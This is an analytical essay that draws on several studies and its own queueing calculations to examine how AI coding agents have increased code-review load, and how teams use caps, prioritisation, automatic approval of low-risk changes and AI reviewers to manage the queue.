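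The 35% rise in comments per change that Chen and Stratton report may also include comments written by software. Pipeline Mag reports that AI tools wrote 23.3% of review comments in the August data. If the 35% figure includes these comments, and AI tools wrote none of the earlier ones, human comments per change rose by only about 4% (own calculation).

The studies also differ in their comparisons, because Chen and Stratton subtract the change at firms without agents, while He and colleagues' coverage figures only compare before and after. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories that adopted agents and 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. If reviews are becoming less thorough everywhere, Chen and Stratton's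 method removes that trend, while a before-and-after comparison includes it in the estimated effect of the company's own decisions. A general trend is unlikely to explain the whole fall at the company He and colleagues studied, though, because automated review overtook human review there within months of the mandate.

Careless reading was the more common response in the programmers' posts that Agarwal and colleagues analysed. The posts aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that not all the firms Chen and Stratton studied were putting more effort into reading code.

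### What vendors report

Companies that sell developer tools have reported larger effects. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a vendor of developer analytics. Faros compared each organisation's period of lowest AI adoption with its period of highest adoption. In the high-adoption period, median time in review was 441.5% longer, or 5.4 times as long, and pull requests merged without review were up by 31.3%.

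On these figures, review became slower and some changes skipped it. But the 31.3% is hard to interpret. If it refers to the number of unreviewed merges, and total merges rose by more than 31.3%, the share without review fell. The comparison also uses only the periods of lowest and highest adoption in each organisation's history. The period of highest adoption is probably recent, so the comparison attributes to AI anything else that slowed review over the years.

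An earlier Faros analysis, from June 2025, covered over 10,000 developers. According to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, which were 154% larger, and review took 91% longer. If reading time grows in proportion to size, reading all this code would take about five times as many hours (own calculation). The teams are unlikely to have had that much time, so they probably skimmed. Pull requests grew much less in size at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Lines of code there rose only slightly faster than the number of pull requests, so each pull request contained about 6% more code (own calculation).

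In the vendor-sponsored survey that Kerner covered, 45% of respondents blamed delays on review capacity. That is their opinion about the cause, and a sponsor that sells a remedy would benefit from that answer.

### Waiting or longer reviews

In the queueing formulas, more changes lengthen the wait for a reviewer but not the review itself. In Chen and Stratton's November results, both grew: changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the active review took 58.5% longer. The total time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, less than either part. This would be impossible if all three figures described the same changes, so they presumably come from somewhat different sets.

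Most of the added "active review" time must have passed while nobody was reading, for example while the author revised the code or waited for the reviewer to look again. If reviewers had spent 58.5% longer reading each of 35.7% more changes, review labour would have risen by 115%. It rose by 43.4%, which allows only about 6% more work per change (own calculation), or two minutes on a half-hour review.

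The measure used by He and colleagues has the same ambiguity, since it runs from the first human review until the change is merged or closed. They also found that the larger delay came after the first review had begun. Much of what these studies record as slower review is therefore probably time spent waiting.

Two extra minutes of review is also a small increase if drafts really did get worse. Under the earlier rule for the best review time, a rise in the error rate from 13% to 25% would justify about 20 more minutes per change (own calculation, using the earlier assumption that reviewers find errors at a rate of 2 per hour). Either the extra revision requests mostly reflected stricter standards, or busy reviewers gave worse drafts less attention than they needed.

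### Why the delays are milder than a fixed-capacity queue predicts

In Begeman's example, a team with fixed capacity receives 36% more changes and its turnaround time becomes six times as long. The firms Chen and Stratton studied submitted 35.7% more changes, but their time to approval rose by only 56%.

Teams with very different starting workloads could see the measured rise in waiting. A team with fixed capacity would see it if only 30% of its review time was booked beforehand, and would still have plenty of spare time afterwards. A team with 90% booked would see the same rise if it increased capacity by 29%, but it would end up 95% booked and close to overload (own calculation, using the simplest queue). Reviewers put in more hours in both cases, so the rise in review labour doesn't show which is more typical. But coding labour fell, which suggests that many developers had to spend less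 time coding to do reviews.

Reviewers' habits can also hide congestion. Suppose a change waits 8 hours for someone to open the review list and another 2 hours behind other changes. If the team's utilisation rises from 65% to 88%, the 2 hours quadruple to 8, but the total wait rises only from 10 hours to 16 (own calculation). This is the same 60% increase that Chen and Stratton measured.

Reviewing also slows the arrival of new changes when the same developers author and review them. While developers review a colleague's change, they start fewer agents and answer fewer of the agents' questions. A growing queue therefore probably slowed arrivals in these firms, as it does for one developer with several agents.

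Averaging over many firms doesn't explain why the slowdown is mild, because waits rise so steeply with utilisation that uneven growth increases the average wait. Suppose all firms start at 60% utilisation with fixed capacity. If each gets 36% more changes, turnaround becomes 2.2 times as long. If half get 20% more and half get 51% more, the average turnaround becomes 2.8 times as long (own calculation). A few badly overloaded firms would have raised the average much further.

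Some companies do report delays on that scale. At Assembled, the median wait for a first review more than quadrupled. Such firms may be rare among Jellyfish's customers, or they may soon start skipping reviews, as the company in He and colleagues' study did. The data could also miss some of their delays, because time to approval can be measured only after someone approves a change, and the changes that have waited longest in an overloaded queue may still be open.

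## Ways to relieve the queue and what each does to waiting time

A team can relieve its review queue by letting fewer changes in, spending less time on each one or finding more hours for review. One example is Begeman's team, which receives 9.5 changes a day, can review 10 and takes 2 days to turn each one around. In the simplest queue, turnaround is one divided by spare capacity, so each remedy's effect depends on how much it adds to the team's spare capacity of half a change a day (own calculation, as is the whole table).

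| Remedy | Arrivals per day | Capacity per day | Turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 10 | 2 days |
| Refuse one change in 19 | 9 | 10 | 1 day |
| Spend 10% more hours on review | 9.5 | 11 | 0.67 days |
| Shorten each review by 20% | 9.5 | 12.5 | 0.33 days |
| Send 30% of changes past human review | 6.65 | 10 | 0.30 days |
| Add an AI reviewer whose comments lengthen each human review by 10% | 9.5 | 9.1 | No steady state |

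The team starts with so little spare capacity that adding 1.6 minutes to each half-hour review would use it all up (own calculation).

The 0.30-day figure is optimistic because the changes that can safely skip human review are usually the quick ones. If they take a third as long to review as the average change, letting 30% of changes skip review removes only 10% of the review work, and the rest still take 0.89 days (own calculation).

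Begeman would shorten reviews by packaging work so that each change requires only one decision from the reviewer. He thinks a 900-line change that involves one decision is quicker to review than a 200-line change that involves five. But reviews also get shorter when reviewers give up. According to Michaela Greiler's *Code Review Surrender & Exploitation*, Salesforce reported about 30% more code and growing review delays, yet review time for its largest pull requests levelled off or fell. Salesforce took this as a sign that reviewers could no longer engage meaningfully with every change.

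The simplest remedy, in theory, is to spend more hours on review. Begeman wants teams to count review as planned work, because most plans allow no time for it and nobody notices when reviewers are overbooked. But developers may resist. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, or just under three hours of a 40-hour week. The five developers described earlier already spend an eighth of their time on it.

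### Caps on open changes

Begeman also recommends a hard limit on the number of open changes. Its effect on waiting time depends on what authors do when they reach the limit.

If authors throw the refused changes away, the team loses 7% of its changes and turns the others around in 0.51 days. If they keep finished changes on their own machines until a place opens up, the recorded turnaround will be 0.80 days, but changes will still take 2 days from completion to approval because the other 1.2 days pass before submission. If the authors help with reviewing instead, and this doubles capacity whenever 10 or more changes are open, the time from completion to approval falls to 0.48 days. The team needs this help only about 7% of the time (own calculation, with the assumptions of the simplest queue).

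A cap therefore works best when it makes authors switch from writing to reviewing. Begeman similarly thinks that engineers with nothing valuable to build should review code already in the queue rather than add more.

Throwing away agent-written changes is less wasteful than it sounds. Begeman expects teams to generate changes of marginal value simply because they can, and then to spend effort reviewing and maintaining them. But a cap on the queue applies regardless of value, so an urgent fix can be turned away while ten cosmetic changes fill the queue. Deciding what is worth doing before an agent starts would take less effort.

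Open-source projects accept code from strangers, whom they can't easily ask to help review. In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher argues that when input grows faster than throughput, a system can keep operating only through backpressure, which slows the senders, or load shedding, which drops some of the work. The project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't trust.

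Closing a pull request removes it from the maintainers' queue, but the contributor may still want the change. They can keep it in their own copy, give up, or ask for the feature in a written request, which somebody then has to read. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote less than 2% of the commits. Turning strangers away therefore loses a project little code at first, but it may lose more later because some of them would have become regular contributors. The paper also cites a study in which about 30% of surveyed contributors whose pull requests had failed said the experience had discouraged them.

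Most projects with a written policy on AI set conditions on its use instead of banning it. Research that Rahman and colleagues cite found such policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required authors to disclose their use of AI.

### Which change to review first

Reordering the queue changes neither arrivals nor capacity, so an overloaded team stays overloaded, but it can reduce the total cost of delay. Begeman follows the product-development writer Donald Reinertsen, who would first take the change with the highest cost of delay divided by review time. Suppose a reviewer finds these three changes, listed in order of arrival (this table and the next are my own calculations).

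| Change | Review time | Cost of delay per hour | Cost of delay ÷ review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming some variables | 2 hours | $10 | 5 |
| Feature that is holding up a launch | 3 hours | $300 | 100 |
| Fix for failing payments | 1 hour | $200 | 200 |

| Rule | Order | Total cost of delay | Average turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Renaming, feature, fix | $2,720 | 4.3 hours |
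| Shortest first | Fix, renaming, feature | $2,030 | 3.3 hours |
| Highest cost of delay first | Feature, fix, renaming | $1,760 | 4.3 hours |
| Highest ratio first | Fix, feature, renaming | $1,460 | 3.7 hours |

We can see why the ratio works by comparing two neighbouring changes with review times r₁ and r₂ and hourly delay costs h₁ and h₂. Reviewing change 1 first delays change 2 by r₁ and so costs h₂r₁, while reviewing change 2 first costs h₁r₂. Change 1 should therefore go first if h₂r₁ < h₁r₂, or equivalently if h₁ ÷ r₁ > h₂ ÷ r₂. Swapping neighbours until no swap saves money sorts the list by this ratio, from highest to lowest.

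The reviewer needs both numbers before she opens the change. Its size gives her a rough idea of the review time, but Begeman notes that review tools show nothing about what a change is worth. When Reinertsen asks members of the same team to estimate the cost of delaying one project, their answers routinely differ by a factor of 50. In the example, an error by a factor of more than 40 would put the renaming first. Smaller errors do less harm. If she overrates the feature and reviews it before the fix, the total cost is $1,760, still far below that of reviewing changes in the order they arrive.

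Many teams mark some changes as urgent. If a fifth of the changes in Begeman's team get priority, they wait 0.12 days on average and the others 2.35, instead of 1.9 days for all changes. If authors mark four-fifths as urgent, those wait 0.40 days and the rest nearly 8 (own calculation). The overall average stays at 1.9 days in both cases, but the non-urgent changes have more time to go stale.

### Meta's automatic approval of low-risk changes

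*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers there produced 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, with agents responsible for over 80% of the increase. The average change that a person merged contained 106% more lines of code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. If both growth figures apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as much code. Meta would then have to exempt about two-thirds of the code from human review to bring the amount people have to read back to its old level (own calculation).

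Meta's response is RADAR, a system that approves and merges some changes automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. Some code, such as code covered by US financial-reporting law, always goes to a person. For other changes, a machine-learning model estimates the risk of a production incident. The safest 50% of changes from automated sources with a good record can go on to the next check, compared with 20% from other automated sources and, by default, 5% of changes written by people. A language model then reviews the code and must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that every part falls into a safe category, such as deleting unused code or adding tests.

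If an automated change passes, it merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. If a developer's change passes, the developer can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards, or skip human review if the change meets stricter criteria. Postponing a review saves the author from waiting but doesn't reduce the reviewer's work, so only skipped reviews lower reviewer utilisation.

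Meta also limits arrivals at their source by capping each automated task at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day. A task qualifies for automatic merging only if it has caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 by the time of the study. Its changes were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues caution that this is not a causal estimate, and the way RADAR selects changes could explain much of the gap. In their example of the risk model's accuracy, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Unflagged changes would then cause incidents about a thirteenth as often as flagged ones, even if reviewers treated them all alike (own calculation).

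The paper also reports that median time to close fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, and Houck reads the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. Changes also spent 35% less time waiting for and undergoing review. Both figures compare changes that RADAR handled with changes that people reviewed, so they don't show whether the human queue became shorter. Adams and colleagues mention that RADAR may have affected waits for the remaining changes, but give no figures.

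### When to send work to a busy human queue

Meta lets each part of the company choose its own risk threshold. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, argue that such a threshold should also move with the backlog. In their model, each task arrives with a risk score s. The manager can let the AI's decision stand, at an expected cost c(s) that rises with risk, or escalate the task to a person at a fixed cost f. Escalation also delays the tasks that come later, and Wang and Rachev call this extra cost the shadow price of capacity. A task should go to a person only if

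c(s) > f + V(q + 1) − V(q)

where V(q) is the lowest expected future cost with q tasks in the human queue. Each added task does more harm in a longer queue, so the manager should accept more risk as the backlog grows.

In Begeman's team, the shadow price is high at 9.5 arrivals a day, when each additional change adds an average of 40 days of delay, 2 for itself and 38 spread over the changes behind it. At 6.65 arrivals a day, it adds only 0.9 days. If a day's delay costs $40 per change, human review is worthwhile only if it prevents an expected loss of about $1,600 in the first case and $36 in the second, plus the cost of the reviewer's time (own calculation). So once the team has diverted its safest changes, it can justify reviewing the rest more carefully.

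Wang and Rachev prove that when the AI becomes less reliable, for instance on unfamiliar work, the manager should escalate more tasks to human reviewers and accept a longer queue. This works only while the reviewers can keep up. Suppose agents produce 30 changes a day, reviewers can handle 10, and the team's safety standard calls for human review of the riskiest 30%, or 9 changes. If the agents get worse and the standard now calls for 35%, reviewers receive 10.5 changes a day (own calculation). No escalation threshold can then both meet the standard and keep the queue from growing without limit.

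Wang and Rachev's rule for leaving changes unread, like Bartolucci and Vivo's, omits the delay that rework causes, so it overstates how much risk is worth taking when the queue is long.

Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study a system in which every task goes to a chatbot first and only its failures reach a person. Spending more on the chatbot raises its success rate, which reduces arrivals at the human queue. Even at the highest spending, the human side can keep up only if

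Σ λₖ(1 − pₖ) ÷ μₖ ≤ 1

For each task type k, λₖ is the arrival rate, pₖ is the chatbot's best success rate, and μₖ is the rate at which people could complete such tasks if they did nothing else.

Suppose a software team receives 20 routine and 10 difficult changes a day. AI review can settle 80% of the routine changes and 20% of the difficult ones, and the human reviewers can clear either 20 routine or 8 difficult changes a day. The remaining work would take the reviewers 4 ÷ 20 + 8 ÷ 8 = 1.2 days, so they would fall further behind each day. Settling every routine change would only lower this to 1, whereas settling 40% of the difficult ones would lower it to 0.95 (own calculation). An overloaded team may therefore gain little if AI review improves only on routine changes.

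Montanari and colleagues also give a policy that estimates the success rates as it runs and adjusts spending to account for the human queues. It beat simpler rules in simulations. But they designed it for customer support, and they assume that the chatbot's success or failure is immediately apparent. An AI reviewer that wrongly approves a change appears to have succeeded, so a software team would overestimate pₖ until the errors surfaced.

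### Predicting the effort and returning it to authors

A team can also sort changes by how much review they are likely to need. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests that agents had submitted to public projects. They classed the fifth with the most reviews and comments as high-effort, and trained a model to predict which these were from information available at submission, such as the number of lines and files.

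Given one high-effort pull request and one ordinary one, the model ranked the high-effort one higher 96% of the time in a test on later pull requests, and 83% of the time in a test on repositories absent from its training data. Ranking by size alone was right 93% of the time in the first test but only 65% in the second. A team that flagged the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort would catch 69% of the high-effort ones.

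If demanding changes take five times as long to review as others, returning that 20% to their authors would cut the review work by 42% and lower utilisation in Begeman's team from 95% to 55%. Returning a random 20% would lower it only to 76% (own calculation). The saving disappears if the same code comes back in smaller pieces that take just as long to read in total. Dao and colleagues recommend flagging agents' changes with more than 500 added lines and quickly rejecting complex ones that come without a plan, though they admit a size limit could penalise large changes that a project needs.

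The measure of effort is also rough, since a reviewer can read for an hour and write nothing. In the same data, 28% of the pull requests merged within a minute. These count as low effort, but merging that quickly doesn't show how much review they needed.

Even a correct change can take a long time to review if its author has explained it badly. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about who does this extra work. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes as such, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. If these are missing, the reviewer has to make up for them, work that Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt".

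Moving work from reviewers to authors can be worthwhile even if it takes the authors longer. Suppose each author spends 10 minutes on an explanation that saves the reviewer 5 minutes of a half-hour review. The company spends more time on each change, but review capacity in Begeman's team rises from 10 to 12 changes a day and turnaround falls from 2 days to 0.4 (own calculation).

### AI reviewers

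According to Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025), the company's AI assistant supports over 90% of its pull requests, more than 600,000 a month, and helps engineers complete them sooner. In November 2026, Kaia Newman, Murphy-Hill and two other researchers who did the work at Microsoft published a less encouraging result. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most with heavy review loads, then surveyed 2,590.

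Among respondents who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Neither using AI for review nor seeing its comments was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and respondents who used it themselves reported slightly more difficulty (r = 0.16). Yet 68% of respondents said AI had made their reviews faster, while 11% said it had made them slower, and 78% said it had made them better.

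This doesn't show that AI review has no effect, because people with too much to review have more reason to try it. One interviewee wrote his own review agent when he realised that reviews could fill eight hours a day. Suppose teams at 95% utilisation adopt AI review and drop to 85%, while teams at 80% don't adopt it. AI review would have helped the adopters, but they would still find it harder to keep up than the other teams. Newman and colleagues also think that heavy volume leads to adoption rather than the other way round.

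Comparing individuals can also miss the effect because, if AI speeds up one person's reviews, the shared queue gets shorter even for colleagues who don't use AI. The study had almost no comparison group, since only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review.

Growing volume can also hide the benefit. If AI shortens each review by 20% while arrivals rise from 9.5 to 12 a day, turnaround stays at 2 days. Without AI, the same team's queue would grow endlessly at the higher volume (own calculation).

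The survey doesn't show that AI review helps, either. It recorded people's impressions rather than measuring waits, and AI comments take time to deal with. Of the respondents who answered questions about these comments, 89% had checked whether they were valid. Over half found them too long or complex at least half the time, and 28% found them hard or slow to verify at least that often. If checking the comments takes more time than the AI saves, the reviewers' capacity falls.

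Respondents to the same survey could each name two remedies, other than AI review, that had helped most. The last column (own calculation) is the third divided by the second, and shows roughly what share of those who knew a remedy chose it.

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Named it among the two most helpful | Share of those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own changes before submitting | 41% | 27% | 66% |
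| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Someone writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Changes must be ready before review | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Better routing to reviewers | 26% | 12% | 46% |
| Blocking changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
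| Better ways to decide what to review first | 17% | 8% | 47% |

The two most popular remedies shorten human reviews by giving code authors more of the work. Size limits rank low mainly because few people had tried them. Adding people and hours did poorly even in the last column, perhaps because respondents had to take the hours from their own coding time. Newman and colleagues point out that these are opinions about what helped, and that nobody measured the effect on waits or missed errors.

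Respondents' highest-rated use of AI was to review a change before any person looks at it, and 69% had used or seen this. This order affects the queue because if the author deals with the AI's comments first, the human reviewer no longer has to sort good comments from bad ones. The author and reviewer may still disagree about what matters.

### How much to spend on agents

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulated teams of developers and eight kinds of agent in 432 scenarios. For each scenario, it searched for the cheapest team that could deliver the required features, counting salaries, AI use and the cost of bugs that reached users. Those bugs were the largest cost, and 61% of the agent budget went to finding bugs. An agent's capability mattered more than its price, because better agents created fewer bugs and needed less supervision. Teams with weak agents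 were not consistently cheaper than teams without agents.

The simulation assumes that each agent needs 2.5 hours of monitoring a week. A developer's 40-hour week goes first to communicating with colleagues, then to monitoring agents, reviewing architecture proposals, solving problems that agents couldn't, and finally coding. A developer of medium skill working alone spends 20 hours monitoring eight agents and the other 20 on five architecture reviews of 4 hours each. If each agent needed 5 hours a week instead, monitoring alone would fill the week (own calculation, ignoring time saved by good documentation).

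In the simulation, agents review the code line by line, so no change waits for a person to do it. People can still hold up the work, because unreviewed architecture proposals and unsolved problems slow the agents down and lead to more bugs. But a team can't use the results to decide whether to give up human code review, because every simulated team with agents has already given it up.

Herbold also assumes that when agents inspect code again before a release, they are as likely to find a bug they missed earlier as a new one. He calls this optimistic, so repeated checks may find fewer bugs for the money than they do in the simulation.
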